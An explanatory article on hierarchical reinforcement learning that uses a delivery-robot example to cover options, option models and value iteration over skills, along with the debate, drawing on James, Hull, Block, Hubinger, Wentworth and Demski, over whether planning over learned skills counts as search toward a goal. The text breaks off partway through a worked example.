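# Planning over learned skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and whether it is search toward a goal

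## Why detours built from trained skills are disputed

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that builds agents with two or more levels of control. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, or a robot that runs such a program. The lower level consists of skills, which are learned ways of behaving that last several time steps, such as following a corridor or opening a door. The upper level picks the next skill. In some agents the upper level is a planner, which predicts where different sequences of skills would lead and picks one that ends at the goal. Such an agent can reach goals it never met in training, but it does so using skills it learned in training. People therefore disagree about whether it is searching for a way to its goal or replaying what it learned.

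Suppose a delivery robot in an office building drives from the mail room down the north corridor to its charger when its battery runs low. One morning furniture blocks the corridor, so the robot backs out, goes through a side door, crosses the atrium and reaches the charger from the other end. It uses only movements it practised in training, which are following walls, passing through doorways, turning at junctions and docking. The detour is consistent with the view that the robot had a goal and found another way to reach it, and also with the view that it was just driving round the building as it had been trained to do.

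### The basic terms

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) review the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning before extending it to skills. The robot can illustrate each term. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including where it stands, which way it faces, and whether furniture fills the corridor. An *action* is the smallest choice it can make, such as one step forward or a quarter turn. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the outcome was. In this example, the reward is 1 when the robot docks and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in every state. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the robot collects more reward over time.

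Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The *value* of a state under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left( r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, \pi \right)$$

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the charger is 20 steps from the mail room through the corridor and 35 steps through the atrium. The only reward is 1, received on the last step. As long as the corridor stays open, its route has the higher value, 0.99^19 (about 0.83), compared with 0.99^34 (about 0.71) for the atrium route.

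A *model* predicts the next state and the reward for any state and action. *Planning* means using a model to compute values and then using those values to improve the policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes planning as computation that takes the place of real interaction. The furniture changes one entry in the robot's model, which now predicts that a step into the corridor leaves the robot where it was. When the robot recomputes the values, the highest available is 0.71, for the route through the side door, so it goes that way. It can do this without ever having practised with the corridor closed.

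A robot with no model can also produce the same detour. Its policy takes the state as input, and the state includes the furniture. If the trainers often blocked the corridor, the policy may have learned to take the side door when furniture is ahead. Such a robot doesn't predict or compare anything when it turns. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) draws a similar contrast between two strategies for an agent that looks for food among barriers. One stores a path, which maps each location to an action and works for a single goal. The other keeps an updated map of barriers and food and plans a path on it.

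### Skills and levels

A system is hierarchical when it makes decisions about skills as well as single actions. According to *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent starts a skill at the higher level and the skill operates at the lower one. Klissarov and colleagues describe such a system as a library of smaller policies and a mechanism that determines when to invoke them. A skill is usually formalized as an option, which specifies where the skill may start, how it acts and when it stops.

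Skills usually have a limited range. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a routine for docking with a battery charger, which a mobile robot can use only while the charger is in sight, so another skill has to bring the robot within sight of it. Choosing among skills instead of single steps reduces a journey of several hundred small steps to a handful of choices, which makes both learning and planning easier.

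Trained skills determine which detours are available, even to an agent that plans. Klissarov and colleagues imagine an agent using a trained door-opening skill on a stuck door. The door needs an odd push and jiggle that the skill does not include, although an agent free to choose every small movement might have opened it. If the side door in the office had been stuck in this way, the robot could not have got through it by planning over its skill library.

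### A fixed end and varying means

The onlooker who credits the robot with a goal is following a respected tradition, whose best-known statement is in the psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918; preface dated 1890). If a card covers a magnet's poles, James writes, iron filings press against the card forever and never pass around its sides. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon climbs it or finds a way round. A frog under an upturned jar of water also finds a way round. It swims up, meets the glass, explores, then goes back down and comes out under the rim, while air bubbles in the same position stay trapped. James sums up the frog's case as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he calls the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

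Passing the detour test can be a sign that a delivery robot's behaviour depends on a goal, without implying that the robot has a mind. When the corridor is open, a robot that aims at the charger and one that only runs a fixed series of movements look the same. When furniture blocks the corridor, they behave differently, because the robot running the fixed series gets no further than the furniture.

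James also describes a case in which the sign can mislead. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that a mere mechanism would keep moving the stump, so the frog's spinal cord must act for a purpose. Yet in the next chapter James describes such frogs' movements as so regular that they resemble those of a jumping-jack when someone pulls its string. A second built-in response, triggered when the first fails to remove the irritation, would also produce the change of feet. James concedes that reflexes and deliberate acts are both appropriate, and that an outside observer might be unable to tell them apart.

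### What broad training does to the sign

A trained agent may have learned its alternatives, whereas James's frogs were born with theirs. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, the psychologist Clark Hull (1934) proposed a theory of detours based on learned alternatives. His example is a walker whose footpath runs into a pool and who can rejoin the path by going round to the left or the right. Hull treated the two routes as members of a "habit family", a set of separate learned sequences that start from the same stimulus and end in the same reaction. If one is unavailable, another can take its place. Hull supposed that a rat enters its first maze with "a vast repertoire" of such habits, picked up while running about in open space. He also supposed that once one member of the family reaches the goal in a new place, the benefit spreads to the others without practice.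 This makes the theory harder to test, because even a route that the animal has never run in that maze can come from habit. Hull offered both claims as hypotheses and admitted that a crucial test of the early-learning assumption would be difficult.

The same worry applies to any agent with wide coverage, meaning that its training already contained many of the situations and routes used in the test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show how much coverage can affect rerouting. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. They then tested the networks with interference, giving each predicted turn a one in ten chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. A network trained on shortest routes produced valid rides 99% of the time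 without interference and 8% of the time with it. A network trained on random routes stayed at 100%. The random-route network was also far larger, but size does not explain the gap, since a network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes managed only 3% with interference. The random-route network was trained on about three times as many rides as that one, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. Still, training on random routes covers most of the places where a wrong turn could lead, so the network should reroute well with or without search.

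The wandering network may do more than remember. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that it contains a faithful map of the streets and a "goal compass", a signal for the direction of the destination that favours legal turns leading that way. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the network became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Using a compass is more flexible than recalling whole routes, but as Beckmann and colleagues describe it, the compass favours one turn at a time and so does not compare routes. When rides broke down under heavy interference, they traced the failures to the network losing track of its position, even though its map was good. Whether a detour succeeds or fails therefore does not identify the process behind it.

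A simulated warehouse provides a closer match to the blocked corridor. In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent recordings of expert runs and let it retrieve, at each step, the stretch of recording that best matched its current view. When they blocked a passage, always leaving another way open, the success rate fell from 66% to 37%. The agent tried to enter the closed passage in 63% of the blocked runs, and then finished the task in about 30% of those. A successful agent may have worked out a way round, or it may have switched to a recording that already went round, because each task came with four recordings and the blocked passage had to lie on at least one of them, but not all.

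### Pieces, sequences and the rule that chooses

"It was trained to do that" can mean several things, and the dispute over the robot mostly comes from running them together.

Training may have taught the robot the individual skills of following walls, passing through doorways and docking. Nobody disputes this, but these skills alone don't determine its route. The robot made a composed detour if it had never before combined them to go through the side door and the atrium to the charger, and if it worked out that order because the corridor was shut.

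The robot may also have learned the *sequence* of skills in training. Perhaps the trainers closed the north corridor every Friday, and the robot practiced the whole atrium route until it had memorized it. The furniture would then trigger a remembered route, and an onlooker in the atrium would see the same drive whether the robot had remembered the route or planned it.

Or training may have supplied the rule that chooses the sequence of skills. Many hierarchical agents have no separate planner; a learned policy takes in the situation and the goal and picks the next skill. Such a policy can ignore the goal almost entirely. *EVOKE* (2026) tested this with 812 pairs of decisions that had the same state, history and available actions but different goals, so that the right action differed too. The initial trained policy got both decisions right in 19.5% of the pairs. In more than half of its errors,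 it picked the action that suited the other goal. Further training on data in which the researchers had varied the goal more than doubled its score. More training can therefore turn a policy that follows habit into one whose choices depend on the goal.

Training can produce a chooser that searches. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Inside the network, a candidate path grows step by step. When the path runs into a wall, a suppressing signal travels back along it and weakens it, and an alternative path takes over. When the experimenters interfered with that signal, the network's plan went straight through the wall. The network learned this rule through training, and applying it includes dropping one route and trying another, so a choice that comes from a trained rule may still involve search.

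The blocked corridor raises two questions. The first is whether an agent that relies so heavily on trained skills can search toward a goal at all, in the sense of considering alternatives, predicting their results and choosing by how well those results meet the goal. The second is whether a particular detour shows that this robot did so that morning. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. A chess program may search millions of positions and still play its first ten moves from a stored list of openings, and those moves are not evidence of search, however good they are.

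Some researchers doubt that there is a fact of the matter about goal-directedness, the broader notion behind both questions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively, and finds problems with tests of both behaviour and inner mechanism. Search is a narrower notion, and engineers who wrote the planner themselves can read in its code whether it compares routes. They can also log the routes it compared before the robot turned toward the side door. With a trained network, they have to find out by experiment whether it compares routes at all.

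## What counts as searching toward a goal

Researchers disagree about what an engineer should look for in the robot's code to tell whether it searches. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization, which is closely related to search, is "notoriously difficult to define".

Four simple machines show where the definitions differ. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. A complete lookup table stores a response to every possible input. A route finder stores the lengths of many road segments and joins segments into the shortest route to a destination. A formula gives its answer in one step, such as a missile's steering angle calculated from the position and speed of its target. Everyone agrees on how these machines work, so a disagreement over whether they search is about what "search"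 should mean.

### Search as a matter of inner structure

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules or by looking ahead through every possible game, but only the program that looks ahead is an optimizer.

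The thermostat has an explicit objective, the temperature on its dial, but it never evaluates alternatives, so it doesn't count as searching toward a goal. The formula is excluded for the same reason. The route finder counts, since Hubinger and colleagues classify planning algorithms as optimizers. They write that a model that learns the right output for each input separately "will never be" an optimizer of this kind, which rules out tables, at least those produced by training.

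The definition is much harder to apply to a trained network, where nobody wrote the objective in code. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a model is one. They assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A machine that fails their test may still have a goal in some other sense.

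The lookup table comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Programmers first list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply. With each new sentence, it narrows the list to the conversations that match the exchange so far. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought up every reply.

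Block writes that the machine "searches its list", but this is search only in the sense of looking up a file. The machine finds the entries that match what the judge typed and picks one blindly, without ranking replies by where they would take the conversation.

Block also considers the objection that, by his reasoning, every machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, but that a programmer thought of each reply in the table. This difference resembles the one between composing a detour and remembering a route.

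*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this is right about intelligence, the argument would not carry over easily to search, because a table and a planner could give the same answer to every question even though only the planner compared the options.

### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

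The alignment researcher John Wentworth places fewer conditions on how search works internally. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The process is *retargetable*, meaning that the same machinery works when given a different goal. For Wentworth, evaluating consequences is mainly a way to check that the process has worked, and the process itself need not evaluate one plan after another.

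Wentworth wrote the post because many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. People rarely plan a trip to the grocery store that way. They first look for a gap in their calendar, because time is scarce, and then choose whichever store is close to where they will be at that time. Each constraint rules out many plans without anyone having to list them.

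Wentworth makes the same point about A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each place *n* that it has reached, A\* adds the length *g* of the best route so far to an estimate *h* of the distance still to go:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

It then extends the route from the place with the lowest total. The estimate is often the straight-line distance, which would be the length of the shortest route if there were no walls. An estimate that steers the search toward promising options is called a *heuristic*.

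Suppose furniture blocks the north corridor and the delivery robot has reached its side door after 8 steps. The robot has stored the lengths of the segments beyond. Crossing the atrium takes 15 steps, and the charger is 12 steps further. The loading bay is 20 steps from the side door, and the charger is 14 steps beyond that. A\* ranks each partial route by its length so far plus the straight-line distance left to the charger. The far end of the atrium is 10 steps from the charger in a straight line, so its total is 8 + 15 + 10 = 33. The loading bay is 13 steps from the charger in a straight line, so its total is 8 + 20 + 13 = 41. A\* extends the atrium route first and reaches the charger at 35 steps. It then stops without completing the loading bay route, because any route through the loading bay must take at least 41 steps.

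The route finder clearly satisfies Wentworth's definition. The thermostat accepts only one narrow kind of goal and returns a switch position instead of a plan. Block's table takes no separate goal as input. But a table with an entry for every pair of start and destination would take in a goal and return a route, and the definition's wording does not obviously exclude it.

Oliver Sourbut raised a related problem in a comment on the post, using the standard formula for fitting a line to data by least squares:

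$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here *X* and *y* hold the data, and ŵ is the set of coefficients that gives the smallest squared error. The calculation finds the best fit for any data set of the right form without comparing one line with another. Sourbut thinks Wentworth's definition may count this as search, and would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals.

In Sourbut's account, a person can deliberate over a single proposal, as when they recognize a least-squares problem, think of the formula and judge that it will work. If the problem had too many dimensions for the formula to be practical, the same person could have rejected it and looked for something else, a step that the formula itself does not include.

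### Stored solutions inside a search

The robot had already stored the number of steps across the atrium, 15, so it did not work it out that morning. Programmers call this caching. Wentworth says that storing solutions to common subproblems "mostly doesn't steer the search process, just speed it up". If the robot had planned the crossing again from single steps, it would have got 15 again, and the comparison with the loading bay would have come out the same.

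Lucius Bushnaq objected in the comments that a stored solution is also a heuristic. He argued that both apply the same principle, which is to approach a hard problem through a closely related one that is easier, either because it has fewer constraints, as when A\* ignores the walls, or because the answer is already known. Antoine de Scorraille defended the distinction by comparing a stored solution to a cache in programming, which saves the program from calculating the same value twice, whereas a heuristic shrinks the space that the search has to cover.

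Whether stored segments only save time or also steer the search depends on what the robot does when it has no segment for a stretch. Suppose a route across the courtyard would bring the total down to 25 steps, but the robot has no stored segment for it. If the robot can plan that stretch step by step, its stored segments only save time. If it can only combine stored segments, it will never consider the courtyard, so what it has stored also steers the search. Most planners over skills are closer to the second case. But neither Wentworth nor Bushnaq treats stored solutions as a reason to deny that a process is search, and the robot compares the atrium with the loading bay either way.

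### Selection and control

Alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the term "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process. A *selection* process can try any option in its space, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final choice. A *control* process acts in the world and follows only one path through it. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten trajectories and keep the best, and each turn it makes affects what it can do next.

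Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for selection, and Demski objects. A guided missile may contain a simple model of its target's movement and use explicit formulas to work out how to hit it. It would then represent an objective and reason about how to achieve it, but it would not meet their definition because it doesn't search. Plants don't meet it either, although they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without an explicitly represented target. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the point at which they search.

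Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, quoted in *Searching for Search* (2022), is entirely about behaviour. Such a system is a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. A thermostat and its room fit this well. *Searching for Search* warns against applying the same idea to a computation inside a network. An image classifier turns a huge variety of pictures into a few labels, layer by layer, and few people would call that a search for a goal.

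The table shows whether each of the four machines meets each definition. The sources discuss several of these cases or similar ones, and the other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Machine | Optimizer (Hubinger) | General-purpose search (Wentworth) | Weighs proposals (Sourbut) | Selection or control (Demski) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Control |
| Complete lookup table | No | Block's table: no. A table indexed by goal: arguable | No | Control, if it steers events |
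| Route finder with stored segments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| One-step formula | No | Arguable | No | Control, if it steers something |

A robot that drives the route it has found belongs in both of Demski's categories, as a chess program does. Its planner selects among routes on a map, and the robot as a whole controls where it ends up in the building. Selection can succeed while control fails. For example, if the map leaves out the furniture, the planner can pick the best route on the map and still send the robot into the blockage.

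### Planning at the moment of decision and planning beforehand

An agent can plan at the moment of action or ahead of time, as when a route finder works out routes overnight. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses its model to choose what to do in its current state. In *background planning*, it uses the model at other times, or for other states, and stores the resulting values to look up later.

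Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* gives an example of background planning, an agent named Dyna-Q. It stores a value Q(S, A) for every action A in every state S. After each real step, it picks several past situations at random, asks its model what reward R and next state S′ would follow, and adjusts the stored value:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left(R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\right)$$

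The term in brackets is the gap between the old value and what the model now implies, and α sets how much of that gap each adjustment closes. In a maze of 47 squares, an agent that made 50 such adjustments per real step was close to the best route after about three runs. An agent that made none needed about 25. But apart from occasional random moves, both agents chose whichever of the four directions had the highest stored value, without looking ahead at that moment. Lecture slides from McGill University, *Model-Based RL*, put stored values under "Emotions/Intuition" and the use of a model under "Thinking".

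Stored values can go out of date. When Sutton and Barto blocked the short path through a similar maze and opened a longer one elsewhere, their agents wandered behind the barrier for a while without reward before they found the new opening. A decision-time planner would also have had to discover the opening, because its model would have lacked it too. The two kinds of planning differ more clearly when the map stays accurate but the goal moves. Suppose someone moves the charger to the mail room. A decision-time planner that learns the new location can plan a route there at once. An agent with stored values will head for the old location until background planning updates those values.

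Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when it pays to leave the work until the moment of decision. Training has a total amount of optimization power *P*, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The environment has *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce an agent that can do *x* bits of optimization for itself in whatever situation it meets. Training spreads the remaining power over all *N* situations, so the best choice of *x* is

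$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right)$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training, so an agent can have at most 20 bits of search ability. With 10 situations, an agent that cannot search gets 100 bits of tuning for each, while an agent with the maximum search ability has only 20 bits to use in each. With 100 situations, the agent that cannot search gets only 10 bits for each and the searcher still has 20, so search becomes more favourable as the number of situations grows.

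Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. One of them, that situations do not overlap, matters a good deal for skills, because situations in a building often share parts. A docking skill helps on every route that ends at a charger, so training does not have to divide the effort of learning it *N* ways. Where situations differ mainly in the order the agent needs its skills, the same reasoning favours learning the skills in training and searching over their order later.

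Background planning carried to its limit produces a lookup table. Korf's macro table, which solves a puzzle by looking up stored sequences of moves, is a practical example. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same idea against Block in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He says nobody could write Block's table by hand, since it would have to cover around 10^17,500 conversations. But if a program modelled a person's thinking, automatic rewriting of the kind compilers use to make programs faster could in principle turn it step by step into a table with identical replies. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the intelligence would disappear.

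The question is easier for search. Each time the rewriting replaces a comparison with its stored result, the program makes one fewer comparison when it runs. By the end it makes none, although building the table may have taken a lot of searching. An agent that acts on such a table benefits from an earlier search without searching itself.

### A working definition

For agents that plan over skills, it is useful to ask four separate questions about a decision:

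- Did the agent have alternatives, meaning at least two courses of action that it represented and could have chosen?
- Did it predict the results of those alternatives?
- Did it choose by comparing the predicted results with the goal?
- Would a different goal, with the same map and the same skills, have led it to a choice that suited the new goal?

A decision is search toward a goal if the answer to every question is yes. The alternatives can be unfinished routes, or whole classes of routes that one constraint rules out, so the planner does not have to generate complete routes and then discard the bad ones (babble and prune). The definition applies to one decision at one level of the hierarchy. A planner may search over skills while the wall-following skill beneath it only reacts, and the same planner may search the first time it faces a problem and reuse the answer the next time.

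Responding to a changed goal is not enough to count as searching toward it. A thermostat responds when someone turns its dial, and a table indexed by destination gives a new route for a new destination, but neither compares predicted results. The changed-goal test helps show whether a search is directed at a particular goal. A robot that predicted where each route led and always took the best-lit one would be searching, but not for its charger, and it would still take the best-lit route if the charger were moved. Psychologists test rats for goal-directed action in much the same way, by making the food less attractive. Even a chess program built only to win can pass, because a programmer could reverse its scoring rule and the program would then use the same search to look for ways to lose.

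Several of these researchers would reject this definition. Hubinger and colleagues do not require predicted results or a goal that could change, and they call a learning algorithm an optimizer even if it tries out settings and scores them directly. Sourbut explicitly does not require full evaluation with a model. Wentworth would probably say that the conditions on alternatives and predictions describe particular methods of search. Demski could accept the definition for selection but would object to treating it as the mark of an agent. Under Flint's definition, a robot and its building together form an optimizing system if the robot reliably reaches its charger from anywhere in the building despite obstacles, whether it plans its detours or remembers them.

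## Options and planning with models of them

The working definition is easiest to apply to an agent whose designers wrote down every part of the planner as a formula, as Sutton and colleagues did for options in 1999. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) lists four steps in which such an agent usually develops. First, someone poses a subtask, such as reaching a doorway. The agent then learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model. The first three steps can be finished before anyone gives the agent a goal, but the planning cannot start until then.

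### The three parts of an option

An option consists of an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition, written ⟨I, π, β⟩.

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy π determines the agent's actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

Sutton and colleagues use the example of opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, follows a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. An option can also stop because it has failed. The docking option stops when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger.

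An option's policy responds to what happens as it runs. If the delivery robot drifts toward the wall of a corridor, the corridor option steers it back, whereas a macro-action would carry on with the next stored movement. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can combine long skills and single actions in the same calculation.

Some options need a time limit, such as giving up on a door after 50 steps. Sutton and colleagues allow for this by letting the policy and the termination condition depend on everything that has happened since the option started, but not on anything before that.

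### Why options form a semi-Markov decision process

The standard setting for reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and each action takes one time step. In a *semi-Markov decision process*, or SMDP, a choice can take any number of steps, and the number can be random. Sutton and colleagues prove that if an agent in an MDP chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each one to its end, its decision problem is an SMDP.

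The proof is short. An SMDP needs a set of states, a set of choices and, for each choice in each state, an expected discounted reward and a probability for every combination of where the choice ends and how long it takes. The states are those of the original MDP, and the choices are the options. The rewards and probabilities are determined by the environment's response to each action and the option's policy and termination condition. For example, the probability that the corridor option ends at the side door after exactly 8 steps is the sum of the probabilities of all the 8-step paths the option could take to that door. This sum doesn't depend on what the robot did before it started the option.

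The theorem requires a fixed set of options because further training could change an option's policy and therefore the probabilities. It also requires the agent to finish each option, so covering agents that stop options early requires extra theory.

Because the choice among options is an SMDP, existing planning methods for SMDPs apply to it directly. The agent's single movements are harder to describe, because each one depends on which option is running. A robot arm may pass through the same position while picking up a box and while putting one down, and move differently each time.

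### Predicting what an option will do

A planner over options needs an option model, which predicts the result of running each option from each state where it may start. The model has two parts. The first is the expected reward along the way:

$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left( r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \mid o \text{ starts in } s \text{ at time } t \right)$$

Here *k* is the number of steps until the option ends, which can vary from run to run. The formula gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect while option *o* runs from state *s*.

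The second part predicts where the option will end:

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s', k)\, \gamma^k$$

The term *p*(*s′*, *k*) is the probability that the option ends in state *s′* after exactly *k* steps. The formula multiplies each probability by the discount raised to the power *k* and adds up the results. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the corridor option always ends at the side door, after 5 steps in 80% of runs and after 7 steps in the other 20%. The entry for the side door is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.57. It is below 1 even though the robot is certain to arrive, because it combines the chance of arriving with the discount for the delay.

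Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, interpret this number as a probability. If every step has a 10% chance of ending the whole task, the number is the probability that the robot reaches the side door before the task ends.

The option model leaves out everything between the start and the end except the reward. A planner that uses it can jump from the mail room to the side door in one calculation.

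An agent can learn an option's model by running the option many times from each state and averaging the rewards, durations and end states. Sutton and colleagues also describe a method for options whose policy and stopping rule depend only on the current state. After every step, the agent updates the models of all the options that would have chosen the action it just took. It can therefore learn about an option it has never run from start to finish. In their test, the agent moved at random in a grid with no goal, and it learned accurate models significantly faster with this method than by averaging complete runs.

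In a small grid, a table can hold an entry for every possible end state. In larger problems, the model has to summarize the end states, and Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to predict only the average end state, which is enough for planning if values are a linear function of the state. If they aren't, the average can be misleading. For example, if an option ends at the left door half the time and at the right door the other half, the average is a point in the wall between them. The error grows as the planner chains predictions together. The second way is to group end states, for instance by room. This allows fast planning over long sequences, but the model no longer predicts where in the room the robot will be, so the planner may choose a worse route.

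### Value iteration over options

Value iteration is a standard planning method that improves its estimates of value in repeated sweeps over all the states. The version for options is:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \left( r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o\, V_{k-1}(s') \right)$$

Here *O*ₛ is the set of options that may start in state *s*, and *V*ₖ(*s*) is the estimated value of *s* after *k* sweeps. For each available option, the planner takes the reward expected while the option runs and adds the estimated value of each state where the option might end, multiplied by that state's entry in the model. The highest total becomes the new value of *s*. Once the values stop changing, the agent picks the option with the highest total in its current state.

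The options and the predictions *p* come from earlier learning. In the navigation tasks below, the goal affects planning only through the reward for reaching it, which also sets the goal state's starting value. A new goal therefore requires new values, but the rest of the model stays the same.

*Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 1998) proves that the value estimates always converge to a single answer. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by a factor below 1, and the factor is smaller when the options last longer. With single actions and a discount of 0.9, the factor is 0.9, so up to 35% of the original error can remain after ten sweeps. If every option lasts at least 5 steps, the factor is at most 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and at most about 0.5% of the error remains after ten sweeps.

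Value iteration can be background planning, because the agent may finish all the sweeps before it moves. If it keeps only the values of states, it still has to use its option models at each choice to compare the predicted results of the available options. If it has stored a value for every option in every state, it can look up the highest value for its current state, as Dyna-Q does with single actions.

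### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four rooms joined by four one-cell hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9. A move into a wall left the agent where it was. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor was 0.9.

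Each room had two hallway options, one for each exit, making eight in all. A hallway option could start anywhere in its room, or in the other hallway leading into that room. Its policy took the shortest path to its target hallway while keeping the risk of stumbling into the other hallway low. The option ended as soon as the agent left the room. The planning runs used hand-built options and were given accurate models of them. Elsewhere in the same work, agents learned the hallway policies and the option models from random movement with no goal state, so the planner could have used learned options and models.

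The first goal was one of the hallways. The planner started with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. With only the four basic actions, accurate values spread by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had a value of 0. With only the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every state in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second gave them to every state in the grid. The values still changed slightly in later sweeps, but the planner already had the best option for every state after the second sweep.

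Each sweep also took less computation with the hallway options, because in a typical cell the planner evaluated two options with two possible end states each, instead of four actions with four possible results each.

This goal favoured the hallway options because some of them led straight to it. In a harder test, the goal was in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could not solve this task because they took the agent only to hallways. When the planner could use both the hallway options and the basic actions, values spread one cell per sweep until they reached the nearest hallway after two sweeps, then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere. With basic actions alone, only the states within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

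In the third sweep, a state in the lower right corner received its first value above zero. This value stood for a plan to go up to a hallway and then back down to the goal. In the next sweep, the planner replaced this plan with a more direct route that had a higher value for this goal. Nobody had trained the agent on either route. The planner found both by combining skills and single steps in its calculation.

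Precup and colleagues ran a related experiment in which the agent learned its skills. They picked four random locations in an empty grid, and during a random walk the agent learned an option for travelling to each one, along with the option's model. They then used each position in the grid as a goal. The planner's values became accurate faster with the options than with basic actions alone, even though the four locations were not chosen to be useful. The walk must have covered most of the grid to produce accurate models, but the agent learned the skills before it had any of these goals, so it cannot have been recalling routes it had practised for them.

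Both experiments measured how quickly planning produced good values. Neither tested whether the agent would find another route if one was blocked. They also used grids small enough for the planner to update every state in each sweep. Sutton and colleagues say that large problems often have too many states for even one full sweep, so a practical planner must choose which states and options to consider. Options do not solve that problem, and adding too many of them can slow planning.

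### Two routes to the charger

A small calculation shows what happens when a route closes. Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and needs to reach its charger. To keep the numbers simple, every movement succeeds and the discount is 0.9. The charger has a value of 1 and there are no other rewards, so a place *k* steps from the charger by the best available route is worth 0.9ᵏ. The robot has already learned five options and their models:

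| Option | From | To | Steps | Entry in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Junction | North door | 5 | 0.59 |
| A2 | North door | Charger | 5 | 0.59 |
| B1 | Junction | Atrium | 6 | 0.53 |
| B2 | Atrium | Charger | 10 | 0.35 |
| Return | North door | Junction | 5 | 0.59 |

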